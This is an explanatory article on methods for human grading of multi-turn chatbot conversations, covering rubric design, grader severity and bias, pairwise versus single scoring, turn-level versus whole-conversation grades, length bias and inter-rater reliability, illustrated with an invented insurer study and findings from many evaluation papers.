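# How people grade multi-turn AI conversations: criteria, blinding, shuffling, grader assignment and reliability

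## What a grading study does and where its errors come from

A grading study compares chatbots by having people, called graders, read conversations and score them against written criteria. Companies run such studies before they release or buy a chatbot, and academic groups run them to test claims about safety or usefulness. A conversation is an exchange of several turns, each a single message from the chatbot or the user. The user may be a real person or a language model playing one. Each conversation starts from a scenario, a situation or user profile on which the researchers can run every chatbot they want to compare. A criterion is one quality or behaviour that a grader judges, such as whether the chatbot noticed a danger. The rubric is the full set of criteria with their scales, definitions and scoring rules.

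Studies vary widely in size. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians read 90 conversations between three general-purpose chatbots and simulated users, many at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians independently scored each conversation on five dimensions of safety, without knowing which chatbot it came from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot covering television spoilers, meal planning and travel, in which seven graders made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations.

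### An invented study

Suppose a health insurer is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, to answer its members' questions about symptoms and medicines. Its researchers write 100 scenarios. In one, a man with flu asks how much paracetamol he can take. He has been drinking a cold remedy all day that contains the same drug, but he doesn't mention it until his fifth message unless the chatbot asks. A language model plays the user in every scenario, once with each chatbot, which produces 200 conversations of about ten messages a side.

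The rubric has four criteria: medical accuracy, attention to what the user has already said, safety, and clarity. Graders mark each from 1 to 5, and the average of the four marks is the conversation's score. The insurer hires four nurses and gives each 50 conversations, so that one nurse reads each conversation. Chatbot A's conversations are ready first. Nora and Omar start that week and take most of them, while Petra and Sam join later and read mostly chatbot B's.

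| Grader | Conversations with A | Mean score for A | Conversations with B | Mean score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40 | 4.2 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Omar | 30 | 3.8 | 20 | 3.7 |
| Petra | 20 | 3.4 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Sam | 10 | 3.0 | 40 | 3.0 |
| All | 100 | 3.80 | 100 | 3.42 |

No nurse scored the two chatbots more than a tenth of a point apart, and two of the four scored B slightly higher. Yet A is ahead by 0.38 of a point in the bottom row, so the insurer announces that A is the better and safer chatbot. A textbook significance test would support the announcement, because if scores within each chatbot have a standard deviation of about 0.8, a gap this large would arise by chance in roughly one in a thousand studies.

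### What goes into a score

Researchers who study exam marking have long dealt with this problem by writing each score as a sum. For the insurer's study the sum is:

*score = overall average + chatbot + scenario difficulty + grader severity + that grader's taste for that chatbot + leftover noise*

Every term after the overall average is an amount in points, positive or negative. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) presents a sum of the same kind in a tutorial on generalizability theory, a set of statistical methods for splitting the variation in scores into its sources. For AI benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit models that separate sources of variation and the difficulty of individual items.

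Subtracting B's average from A's shows what a published gap contains. The overall average cancels, and what remains is:

*gap = difference between the chatbots + difference in average scenario difficulty + difference in average severity + difference in average taste + difference in average noise*

The insurer wants to know only the difference between the chatbots. Scenario difficulty doesn't bias that difference, because both chatbots faced the same 100 scenarios. If the insurer had run A on fifty of them and B on the other fifty, any difference in difficulty between the halves would have become part of the measured difference between the chatbots.

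Severity is a grader's general tendency to score low or high, whatever the conversation. The nurses' averages centre on about 3.6. Nora marks roughly 0.6 above that, Omar 0.2 above, Petra 0.2 below and Sam 0.6 below. Weighting these differences by the share of A's conversations that each nurse read gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.20. The same calculation for B gives −0.20. Severity alone therefore puts A ahead by 0.40, slightly more than the gap the insurer announced. If each nurse had read 25 conversations from each chatbot, severity would have shifted both averages equally and not affected the gap.

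Graders can differ greatly in severity. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), the share of simulated user messages that each grader called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the scores that 15 graders had given to a set of summaries for OpenAI. They estimated each grader's severity and any tendency to score near the middle of the scale. T5 led the other models on raw averages, but after the adjustment two models trained on human feedback scored above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The choice of winner therefore depended on how the analysis treated the graders, though the new ranking is uncertain because the researchers had to fit their statistical model separately for each summarising system, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

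Errors from a grader's taste are harder to remove. Suppose Omar dislikes long bulleted replies, which A often produces, and scores A 0.4 lower because of them but doesn't change his scores for B. Even if all four nurses read equal shares of both chatbots' conversations, his dislike lowers A's average by 0.1. Adding 900 scenarios would not help, because Omar would dislike the bullets in those too. Adding graders who do not share his dislike would help. With eight nurses, the effect shrinks to 0.05.

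Kishore illustrates a closely related point with simulated data in which the scorers are automated graders (language models that score with a rubric). Scoring every response five times with one model raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of dependability from 0 to 1, only from .74 to .78. Scoring each response once with each of three models raised it to .87. Repeated scoring averages out a scorer's random variation but does not change its preferences.

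Noise is whatever the other terms don't cover, such as the effect of a tired grader, a misread message or a simulated user who happened to be unusually vague. Its effect shrinks as the number of conversations grows. The sum is a simplification because it has no term for how well a particular chatbot handles a particular topic. If chatbot A is good on medicines and poor on rashes, that difference ends up in the noise.

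### Why several turns are harder to grade than one answer

Many early chatbot studies did not grade whole conversations. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots. In 16 of them, people graded a single chatbot reply added to the end of an existing conversation between humans. Only two had graders talk with the chatbot themselves. Grading one reply takes little work, and the replies can be compared directly because every chatbot answers the same message. But a grader who sees only one reply from a chatbot cannot tell whether its replies fit together over a conversation.

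Some faults exist only across turns. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, give repetition and contradiction as examples. In its second reply, a chatbot might tell the man with flu to count the paracetamol in every product he takes, then in its eighth approve two more tablets without counting the cold remedy. A grader who saw only the eighth reply could mistake it for ordinary advice. *SKG-Eval* (2026), which proposes an automatic scoring method, formally requires the score for a turn to depend on the whole conversation up to that point. To score a turn this way, a human grader has to remember the earlier turns or scroll back to them.

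When a language model plays the user, the conversation can also become repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models conversed from 50 different opening sentences, and 35 of the conversations fell into loops of near-identical sentences within 25 turns. A grader who sees such a loop in a chatbot study has to decide how much the chatbot is to blame for it.

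Safety failures can appear late in a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with simulated patients for up to 20 turns and recorded when each chatbot first crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that the patient would certainly be fine. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed path, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted its pressure to the chatbot's replies. A language model judged the breaches, so the exact turns are somewhat uncertain, but a study that stopped after three turns would have missed many of them.

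Long conversations also take more time to grade. Bentley and colleagues capped theirs at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the clinicians' grading time. Even so, each clinician read an average of 45 conversations, up to 180,000 words in total, and filled in a form of more than 30 items for each. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, graders took 56.1 minutes on average to grade 60 dialogues on only two criteria. This workload can also limit what researchers test. Because *AttuneBench* (2026) asked participants for several judgements at every turn, only 38 of its 200 conversations went past six turns, so few could show failures that occur later.

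Two chatbots given the same opening soon produce different conversations, and this affects a comparison more than any other difficulty. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots on 106 scenarios with a simulated teenager whose every message depended on the chatbot's last reply. They could compare what happened when the teenager accepted or declined outside help only where the chatbot had offered it. The user's behavior also affects the results. Without a special safety prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit.

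In the insurer's study, suppose chatbot B immediately asks the man with flu what else he has taken. It learns about the cold remedy and has to deal with a possible overdose from its second reply onwards. Chatbot A does not ask, and has four easy exchanges before the subject comes up. A nurse who reads A's conversation may find it smoother and mark it higher, although B did the more important thing by asking. Running both chatbots on the same scenario therefore ensures little more than the same starting point. The conversations then differ partly because of what each chatbot does, which belongs in its score, and partly because of chance in how the simulated user responds, which adds noise.

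### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how closely graders agree when they score the same conversations independently. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are said to measure, which they may not do even when graders agree.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens. Pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies on three criteria, including "information content", with only a one-line definition of each. Two of the pairs scored the same replies repeatedly and discussed their disagreements until their average agreement passed a preset threshold of 0.7. But one pair came to judge information content by how specific a reply was, and the other by how many sentences it had and whether its facts were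 right. Agreement between the two pairs on that criterion was low. A long, correct and vague reply would score well with one pair and badly with the other, so at least one pair was wrong about how much information it conveyed, however well its members agreed. If only that pair had graded the replies, its high agreement would have looked like a sign of quality.

Agreement between graders cannot expose an error they all share. In the score model, severity and taste describe differences between graders, and a shared error produces no such difference. If all four nurses mistake length for thoroughness, and A writes longer replies, the extra marks go into the chatbot term, where they cannot be distinguished from merit. Kishore built this sort of error into the simulated data by making the automated graders give longer responses higher marks than the human graders did. The automated scores were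 highly consistent from run to run, and their average correlated at .88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the difference between automated and human scores grew with length.

### Why people still grade

Automated graders now do most of the scoring in large studies because there are too many conversations for people to read. Mock and colleagues used a language model to score 32,555 conversations on 22 criteria, and ten clinicians reviewed 30 of them to check its scores. Those few human grades matter because automated graders can agree with one another and still be too lenient. In an early test in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians rated chatbot behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, but the automated grader never used that rating. Bentley and colleagues found that a later version agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as closely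 as the clinicians agreed with one another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), however, four automated graders scored the same 50 items as human clinicians, and all four passed more answers as appropriate than the stricter clinician did.

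## Scoring each turn, the whole conversation, or two conversations side by side

Before grading starts, researchers have to decide whether a grade refers to one turn or to the whole conversation, and whether graders score one chatbot at a time (single scoring) or choose between two (pairwise scoring). Each of the insurer's nurses read a whole conversation and gave it one set of marks. The insurer could instead have asked for marks after every reply, or shown a nurse two conversations and asked which was better.

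Suppose chatbot A gives the man with flu nine good replies and a dangerous one that approves two more tablets. A nurse who grades every turn marks that reply down, so the insurer can see where the conversation went wrong. A nurse who gives one grade at the end has to decide how much weight to give the dangerous reply against the nine good ones. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) favours turn grades, arguing that a grade for the whole conversation cannot identify the reply that left a user dissatisfied.

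With pairwise scoring, a nurse can read A's and B's conversations on the same scenario and choose the better one. Researchers can also run the comparison turn by turn. The grader writes a message, both chatbots answer it, and the conversation continues from the reply she thinks is better. Both chatbots always answer the same messages, so they cannot drift into different conversations. But the earlier replies come from both chatbots, so nobody reads a full conversation with either one. A chatbot that tends to repeat itself may not do so when the other chatbot wrote half of the earlier replies.

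Pairwise scoring corrects for graders' severity, which produced the insurer's false result, because Nora's generosity cancels out when she chooses between two conversations. Her tastes still affect the choice. But a choice doesn't show whether either conversation was good enough, since a nurse may be picking the less dangerous of two dangerous ones. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of chatbots, and the 18 in *SAFE-Teen* would form 153 pairs.

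### Five methods tested on the same chatbots

The main direct comparison of these designs, by Smith and colleagues, is now four years old. They asked paid online workers to play a character while chatting with one of four chatbots from the BlenderBot era, with six messages on each side. The reference was BlenderBot itself, which had 2.7 billion parameters and a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens (word fragments) long. The other three were the same model without the length rule, a version with 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations.

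Graders said which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. Four of the five methods covered every combination of two choices: scoring each turn or the whole conversation, and judging chatbots one at a time or in pairs. In the fifth, graders compared two conversations, each of which a chatbot had held with itself.

To compare pairs of conversations, Smith and colleagues used ACUTE-Eval, which Li, Weston and Roller published in 2019. Graders read two finished conversations and answer a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The method's designers tried several wordings and kept the ones on which graders agreed most. Researchers can reuse old conversations when a new chatbot appears. Fifty conversations from each of two chatbots give 2,500 possible pairs, but those pairs come from only 100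 conversations, which may not be typical.

The table gives the reference chatbot's win rate on the preference question, where 50% means no preference. For the single-scoring methods, the researchers repeatedly drew random grades for two chatbots and counted how often the reference chatbot's was higher.

| Rival | Pairs of turns | Pairs of conversations | Single, every turn | Single, final grade |
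|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversational fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

The 93% partly reflects how the researchers counted. They left out the first reply and counted each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns. Counting by majority enlarges any steady advantage. For example, a chatbot with a 70% chance of winning each of five turns, independently, would win the majority in 84% of conversations. When Smith and colleagues counted all turns equally, the win rates for pairs of turns were 80%, 63% and 48%. Pairs of turns still separated the chatbots best on fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin than before, and pairs of conversations did best on length, by a wider margin than before.

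Smith and colleagues suggest a different explanation for each row. The model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. A grader who is mid-conversation and can see a sensible alternative on the screen notices this at once, but one reading a finished transcript may miss it. When asked which chatbot sounded more human, graders chose the reference chatbot 93% of the time when comparing pairs of turns, but only 54% of the time when comparing pairs of conversations between a person and a chatbot.

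The smaller model's weaknesses were subtle and may have become noticeable only over a whole conversation, but this is the least certain of the explanations. The researchers expected the reference chatbot to be better and treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. However, earlier work had found no significant difference between these models. If the two models were about equally good, the method that gave 49% was the most accurate.

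Final grades were also unsteady. When Smith and colleagues divided the results into blocks of 45 minutes' work, the standard deviation of win rates between blocks was 14 to 16 percentage points for final grades and 6 to 9 for pairs of self-chat conversations. Single scores also depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers collected them for all four chatbots at the same time. A team that compared a new chatbot's scores from June with scores from March could mistake a change of graders for an improvement in the chatbot.

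Mixing one judgement on a pair of turns with every five on pairs of self-chat conversations gave a compromise between the two methods. The win rates were 69%, 80% and 54%, which did not match the best single method in every comparison.

### Newer chatbots and longer conversations

Those four chatbots were far weaker than current ones, which rarely give nonsensical replies. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison, though a few have used two of the methods on the same material.

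The closest study is *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025). It compared the human-written replies in a negotiation exercise of 23 exchanges with replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Thirty-eight people each covered about half of the exchanges, first choosing between the two replies at every turn and later rating both.

In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of the participants chose the model's reply, yet average ratings did not differ significantly on five of six qualities. The ratings for overall quality did show a trend, with the model falling further behind by 0.029 of a point per turn, or about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale over the whole exercise. The choices showed no significant trend, but the researchers tested only 23 percentages, one per turn, which may have been too few to detect the decline. Their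 analysis of ratings used every individual rating.

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people judge voice chatbots in pairs and on a rubric of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and the two methods produced different winners. Step-Audio-Chat came first in the pairwise choices and GPT-4o Realtime fourth. On the rubric, GPT-4o Realtime came first with 77.4% and Step-Audio-Chat third with 71.9%. The pairwise gap between them was 19 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means Step-Audio-Chat would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons between the two. Du and colleagues conclude that the methods separate chatbots reliably only when the gap is large.

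Choosing between two whole conversations can be hard. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two graders compared each of 175 pairs and could also call a tie. They agreed on 47.4% of the pairs, and on 65.1% when the researchers left out ties, where guessing would give about half. *HEART* (2026) had graders compare two replies to the same emotional conversation, and reported an inter-rater reliability of 0.673, against 0.189 for the whole-conversation comparisons. Two replies to the same message are less to read and remember, but this may explain only part of the gap because the conversations and chatbots also differed.

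Grading single turns does not guarantee agreement either. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians labelled 492 chatbot replies in crisis conversations as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and judged whether each was fit to send. Reliability was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, barely better than chance, and the researchers withdrew the labels. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they checked the final reply against specific criteria, such as whether it named a crisis line. The questions were different, so the result does not show that turns are harder to grade than conversations. The safety question may have been too broad, and labels for specific behaviours might have worked better. This kind of coefficient can also fall towards zero when nearly every reply gets the same label.

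With an automated grader, it sometimes matters little whether you score each turn or the whole conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored each exchange separately, and the average of those scores closely tracked its score for the whole conversation. But it scored each exchange without the earlier ones as context, so its turn scores would miss faults that exist only across turns.

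Other recent projects use human judgements mainly to test such automated graders. *InterMT* (2025) contains human judgements of individual turns and whole conversations, and measures how well models reproduce them. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) checks a model of user satisfaction against feedback from real users.

### Preference for longer answers

The two chatbots in the 2022 study's length comparison were the same model and differed only in that one had a minimum reply length. The version with the minimum won 77% of the time when graders saw two conversations side by side, and 58% when they gave each conversation its own final grade. A grader who reads one conversation has no fixed idea of how long a reply should be, but an eight-line answer looks thorough next to a three-line one. Graders who preferred the longer replies explained their choice with words such as "information"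 and "detailed", while those who preferred the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

Smith and colleagues counted this as a success for pairwise scoring because it detected a real difference. For the insurer, it is a success only if longer replies help its members. If chatbot A gives the same advice in 200 words that chatbot B gives in 80, nurses comparing them side by side may prefer A, even though a man with a fever would rather read B's reply.

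Length bias also affects single scoring. In *DistressBench*, where automated graders checked each final reply against a list of criteria, longer replies to the same task tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. The top model wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 across the models tested. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues warn that the adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. In *MindEval* (2025), instructing an automated grader to penalise long turns lowered all the scores.

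Length can also put users off. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) suggests that replies that are too long or too short may reduce satisfaction. A study should therefore report how long each chatbot's replies were and check whether the winning chatbot still wins among pairs of similar length. If the lead disappears, the researchers need to find out whether the extra words were useful.

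### How turn grades become a final grade

A final grade need not be the average of the turn grades. In the 2022 study, workers marked every reply from a chatbot and then graded the whole conversation from 1 to 5. This allowed Smith and colleagues to fit a regression of the form:

*final grade = constant + b₁ × grade for reply 1 + b₂ × grade for reply 2 + … + b₆ × grade for reply 6*

Each *b* shows how much the final grade rises when that reply's grade rises and the others stay the same. The values were generally larger for later replies. This suggests a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they saw last.

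Suppose, for illustration, that the weights for six replies were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A chatbot that failed only on its first reply would score 20 of the 21 points, or 95%. One that failed only on its last would score 15, or 71%. With equal weights, both would score 83%.

The later replies may have deserved more weight, because the early ones were often greetings, which show little about a chatbot's quality. The regression therefore does not prove that graders were forgetting the early replies. Smith and colleagues also cite psychological research in which first impressions carry extra weight, and in which the effect of recent impressions is strongest when people judge immediately, as these workers did.

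*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) also provides evidence on recovery. Graders read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, scored three replies in each, and then rated the whole conversation on a new page without being able to go back. A successful suggestion in the last of the three replies affected the overall rating more than one in the earlier two. Of the conversations with no fitting suggestion in the first three exchanges, graders still rated 64% satisfactory overall. Their comments suggest that they forgave the delay as long as a good film came up in the end.

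*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, however, found that users gave more weight to the early turns. Someone who asks a search assistant a question may care most about the first answer, while someone looking for a film cares about the film they end up with. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) recommends giving later turns more weight in measures of satisfaction, but because the results conflict, researchers should first test whether later turns matter more in their own kind of conversation.

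A final grade can also hide a decline. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users' ratings of individual replies averaged 4.36 in the first five turns and 4.12 from turn 15 onwards. People with harder problems probably have longer conversations, which may explain part of the drop. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), people who talked with a robot rated their enjoyment at 3.92 on average during the conversation and 4.50 afterwards, though there were only four of them.

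A good overall grade can hide a dangerous reply from the insurer. Suppose chatbot A approves two more tablets in its second reply and withdraws the advice in its ninth. A nurse may give the conversation a 4 because it ends well, but the man could have swallowed the tablets before the correction. The nurses should therefore record whether any reply was dangerous, separately from the overall grade.

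Graders also need a rule for deciding when a conversation meets a criterion for helpful behaviour. Rein and colleagues counted a criterion as met only if the chatbot's final reply met it, because that is the reply the user ends up with. When they instead gave credit if any reply met it, 202 of 1,500 verdicts by their automated graders changed, 193 of them from unmet to met. Even under this looser rule, they required every reply to be free of harmful advice. That makes sense, because a user can still call a crisis line mentioned six messages earlier, but a later good reply does not undo harm that has already happened.

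### Grading one's own conversation or someone else's

In three of the methods Smith and colleagues tested, the grader was also the person talking to the chatbot. In the methods that compared pairs of conversations, graders read transcripts of conversations they had not taken part in. Reading transcripts is cheaper, and several people can grade the same one, but readers may miss what was obvious to the user. The reference model beat the model without fine-tuning on sounding human 73% of the time in final grades from people who had just talked to the chatbot they were grading, and 54% of the time when people compared transcripts. The first group scored one conversation at a time and the second compared two, so taking part may not explain the whole difference.

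In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five health-coaching chatbots and rated every conversation on 19 questions. Three coaching experts then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions. The intraclass correlation between the users' ratings and the experts' average, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.52 for usability, 0.48 for the quality of goal-setting and 0.25 for whether the chatbot had motivated the user. A single expert would probably have agreed with the users even less, because averaging three experts' ratings reduces the effect of individual differences.

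*Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, seems to contradict this. It compared 1,358 ratings by people who had sent the messages with 380 by substitutes who had not, and found practically no difference. But it compared average ratings, which can match even when users and readers disagree about which conversations were good. Outsiders can also judge whether a translation was usable more easily than whether a coach was motivating.

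Empathy may be the hardest quality to judge without taking part in the conversation. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions as more empathetic than physicians' answers, while people who had taken part in conversations rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners. The paper's own chatbot, Carebot, did well when human reviewers and automated graders scored single replies. But users who held whole conversations with it rated it no higher than the alternative and more often found its replies too practical. The main automated grader was the model that wrote Carebot's training examples, which may have inflated the single-reply scores.

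A language model plays the members in the insurer's study, so nobody can report how the conversations felt. The nurses can judge from a transcript whether the advice on paracetamol was correct and whether the chatbot asked about other medicines. If they had to score whether the man felt reassured, they would only be guessing.

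## Writing criteria that different graders apply in the same way

Suppose the insurer adds the criterion "The chatbot was supportive". When the man with flu mentions the cold remedy, he says he feels stupid. Chatbot A tells him to take no more of either medicine and to ring a poisons helpline now. Chatbot B tells him that many people make this mistake because the packets are confusing. Nora thinks B was supportive because it was kind. Omar thinks A was, because it told the man what to do. Both nurses understood the conversations and disagree only about what "supportive" means.

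### Three ways to write the same criterion

| Version | What the nurse answers |
|---|---|
| Plain scale | How supportive was the chatbot, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)? |
| Described scale | 1: blamed or belittled him. 2: ignored his worry. 3: acknowledged it with a stock phrase. 4: responded to his particular worry. 5: did that and gave him a next step he could take at once. |
| Yes/no behaviours | Did the reply respond to his particular worry? Did it blame or belittle him? Did it give him a next step he could take at once? |

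The plain scale is quick to write and use, and it lets a nurse record that one chatbot was slightly warmer than another. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between Nora and Omar, and each nurse has to decide what a 3 looks like. Researchers still use similar scales. For *ComperDial* (2024), a dataset of chatbot conversations, graders gave a single score from 1 to 5 that covered fluency, consistency, coherence, engagement, fit with an assigned persona and humanness. The researchers described a 1 and a 5 in full sentences, but a 2 only as "relatively bad" and a 4 as "fair enough". A fluent, dull reply that contradicted the persona could reasonably have got a 2, a 3 or a 4.

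With the described scale, two nurses who both notice a stock phrase should both give a 3. But the descriptions assume that support comes in a fixed order. Chatbot A ignored the man's embarrassment, which earns a 2, but gave him a next step, which is part of a 5. The insurer would need a rule for such cases, and the nurses would have to remember every rule it added.

The number of points a scale needs is also hard to guess in advance. For *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), six dialogue researchers tried out draft instructions on 30 chatbot replies and then met to discuss them. After the meeting, the scale for judging whether a reply fits the earlier conversation went from two points to three.

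The yes/no version shows that A gave a next step, B responded to the worry, and neither blamed him. The insurer can count these behaviours across conversations and tell the developers what to fix. But yes/no answers don't capture degree, because a warm sentence and a curt one both get a yes. A chatbot might also get a yes every time by repeating one sympathetic phrase. And the people who write the list decide what counts as support, so a chatbot gets no credit for a kindness they didn't think of.

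Graders can still disagree when a criterion asks only for a yes or a no. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, asked paid graders whether chatbot messages showed various human-like behaviours, with three graders for each of 924 turns. Graders agreed 87% of the time on whether the chatbot claimed a personal history, such as a childhood memory, but only 56% of the time on whether it showed empathy, when coin tosses would give about 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient of inter-rater reliability, was 0.62 for personal history and 0.11 for empathy. A grader can point to the sentence in which a chatbot recalls its childhood, but "Did it show empathy?" is vague even as a yes-or-no question.

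The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out that even the phrasing of a question can affect how well a study tells chatbots apart. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) gives a good example of a full definition. Graders marked chatbot replies as antisocial or not, using instructions that listed what counts, such as a clear insult, and what doesn't, such as arguing in good faith. In the worked examples, calling the user stupid counts, but saying "You're crazy" in reply to the opinion that pizza is the best food doesn't. For borderline replies, graders had to judge whether most people would be shocked. The insurer's list needs equally full definitions. For example, the nurses have to know whether "see your doctor" counts as a next step the man can take at once if it is two in the morning.

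### Yes/no behaviours against scales and pairwise choices

That definition comes from ABC-Eval, a set of 16 yes/no labels that Finch and colleagues compared with the older formats. They used four chatbots from around 2021: BlenderBot 2, Emora, BART-FiD-RAG, which drew on factual documents, and a version of the original BlenderBot that picked its least contradictory reply. Students held 100 conversations with each chatbot, on any topic they liked, and rated their own conversations afterwards. The 400 conversations averaged 30 messages.

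People who had not taken part then graded the transcripts in four ways. They scored eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance, from 1 to 5, both for the whole conversation and for every reply. They also chose between two conversations on each quality, and marked every reply with the 16 labels, which covered behaviours such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user had just written, getting a fact wrong and responding well to an emotion. Different graders repeated the work on 100 of the conversations so the researchers could measure agreement.

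Graders agreed more on most labels than on most scales or pairwise choices, but their agreement on labels was still limited. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, compared two people's labels for nine behaviours across 1,634 replies. The two gave the same answer on 77% to 95% of replies, depending on the behaviour. Those percentages overstate how reliable the labels are, because most replies contain no fault and both graders say so. On self-contradiction, the graders matched on 93% of replies, but the published figures imply that both marked the same 45 or so replies as contradictions, while only one of them marked another 113. When one grader saw a contradiction, the chance that the other saw it too was about 44%.

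Finch, Finch and Choi tested whether the grades captured quality by using them to predict the students' ratings of their own conversations. The labels generally predicted those ratings better than the matching scales did, and pairwise choices predicted them worst. The full set of labels also did better than the full set of qualities in any other format. Emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and errors of common sense were closely tied to the students' ratings, but use of factual knowledge was not. The students were chatting for the sake of it, so this result is not a reason for the insurer to care less about facts.

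The researchers also counted how many differences between chatbots each method could detect. For each label or quality, they tested how many of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair for the pairwise method. The table averages those counts over all the labels or qualities in a method. The times are medians.

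| Method | Pairs of chatbots separated, out of 6 | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 yes/no labels, every reply | 3.31 | 25.6 |
| 1 to 5, every reply | 3.25 | 19.9 |
| 1 to 5, whole conversation | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.75 | 4.4 |

On average, the labels separated the chatbots no better than 1 to 5 scores for each reply. Most of the gain over whole-conversation scores seems to come from grading every reply. Some labels did better than the scale for a similar quality. For example, the self-contradiction label separated five pairs of chatbots, while the consistency scale separated only two. For relevance, the scale did slightly better than the labels. A reduced set of labels took 15.2 minutes per conversation, which was less time than scoring every reply from 1 to 5 but over five times as long as scoring the whole conversation.

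The poor result for pairwise choice seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' study, where comparing two conversations was the best way to detect a difference in reply length. But 32 comparisons are few, and the two conversations in a comparison could be about entirely different subjects. The insurer's nurses would compare conversations that began from the same scenario.

Better-prepared graders may also explain some of the labels' higher agreement. Finch, Finch and Choi had graders practise on three conversations with known answers before they could use the labels, and turned away those who made too many mistakes. They describe no such training for the scales or the pairwise choices.

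They advise keeping the 1 to 5 score for the whole conversation as a quick measure of overall quality, and adding whichever labels suit the study. That seems right, but few studies today should copy the labels unchanged. The four chatbots made common-sense errors in roughly 15% to 20% of their replies, and current chatbots have subtler faults. The insurer would learn more from a label for replies that recommend a dose without asking what else the user has taken.

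### Whether a criterion applies, and how far a chatbot meets it

Some criteria apply only to some conversations. Suppose the insurer adds "warned the user about taking the same drug twice", and this danger arises in 40 of the 100 scenarios. Chatbot A gives the warning in 20 of those 40. If the nurses leave out the other 60 scenarios, A passes 50% of the time. If they record a pass whenever there was nothing to warn about, A passes 80% of the time. Two nurses who follow different rules will record different answers for those 60 conversations even if they agree about every reply.

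In *SAFE-Teen*, by Mock and colleagues, graders decide whether a criterion applies before they score it. Clinicians first set out what a chatbot should and shouldn't do in 72 early scenarios. The team condensed their answers into criteria and revised them over 11 rounds, in which clinicians reviewed and discussed the criteria and used them to score conversations. The resulting 22 criteria include checking for suicidal intent after recent self-harm and not diagnosing mental health conditions. Each criterion applies only if a defined event has occurred and came from the right person. For example, if the teenager has to raise a subject, it doesn't count when the chatbot raises it. If the criterion applies, the grader chooses between pass, partial and fail.

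Clinicians often disagreed about whether a criterion applied. Three of them independently applied the criteria to 30 conversations, which gave 658 pairs of a conversation and a criterion. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 612 pairs (93%), but a majority was easy to reach because in most pairs the criterion did not apply. Alpha across all three clinicians was 0.55, and Mock and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies.

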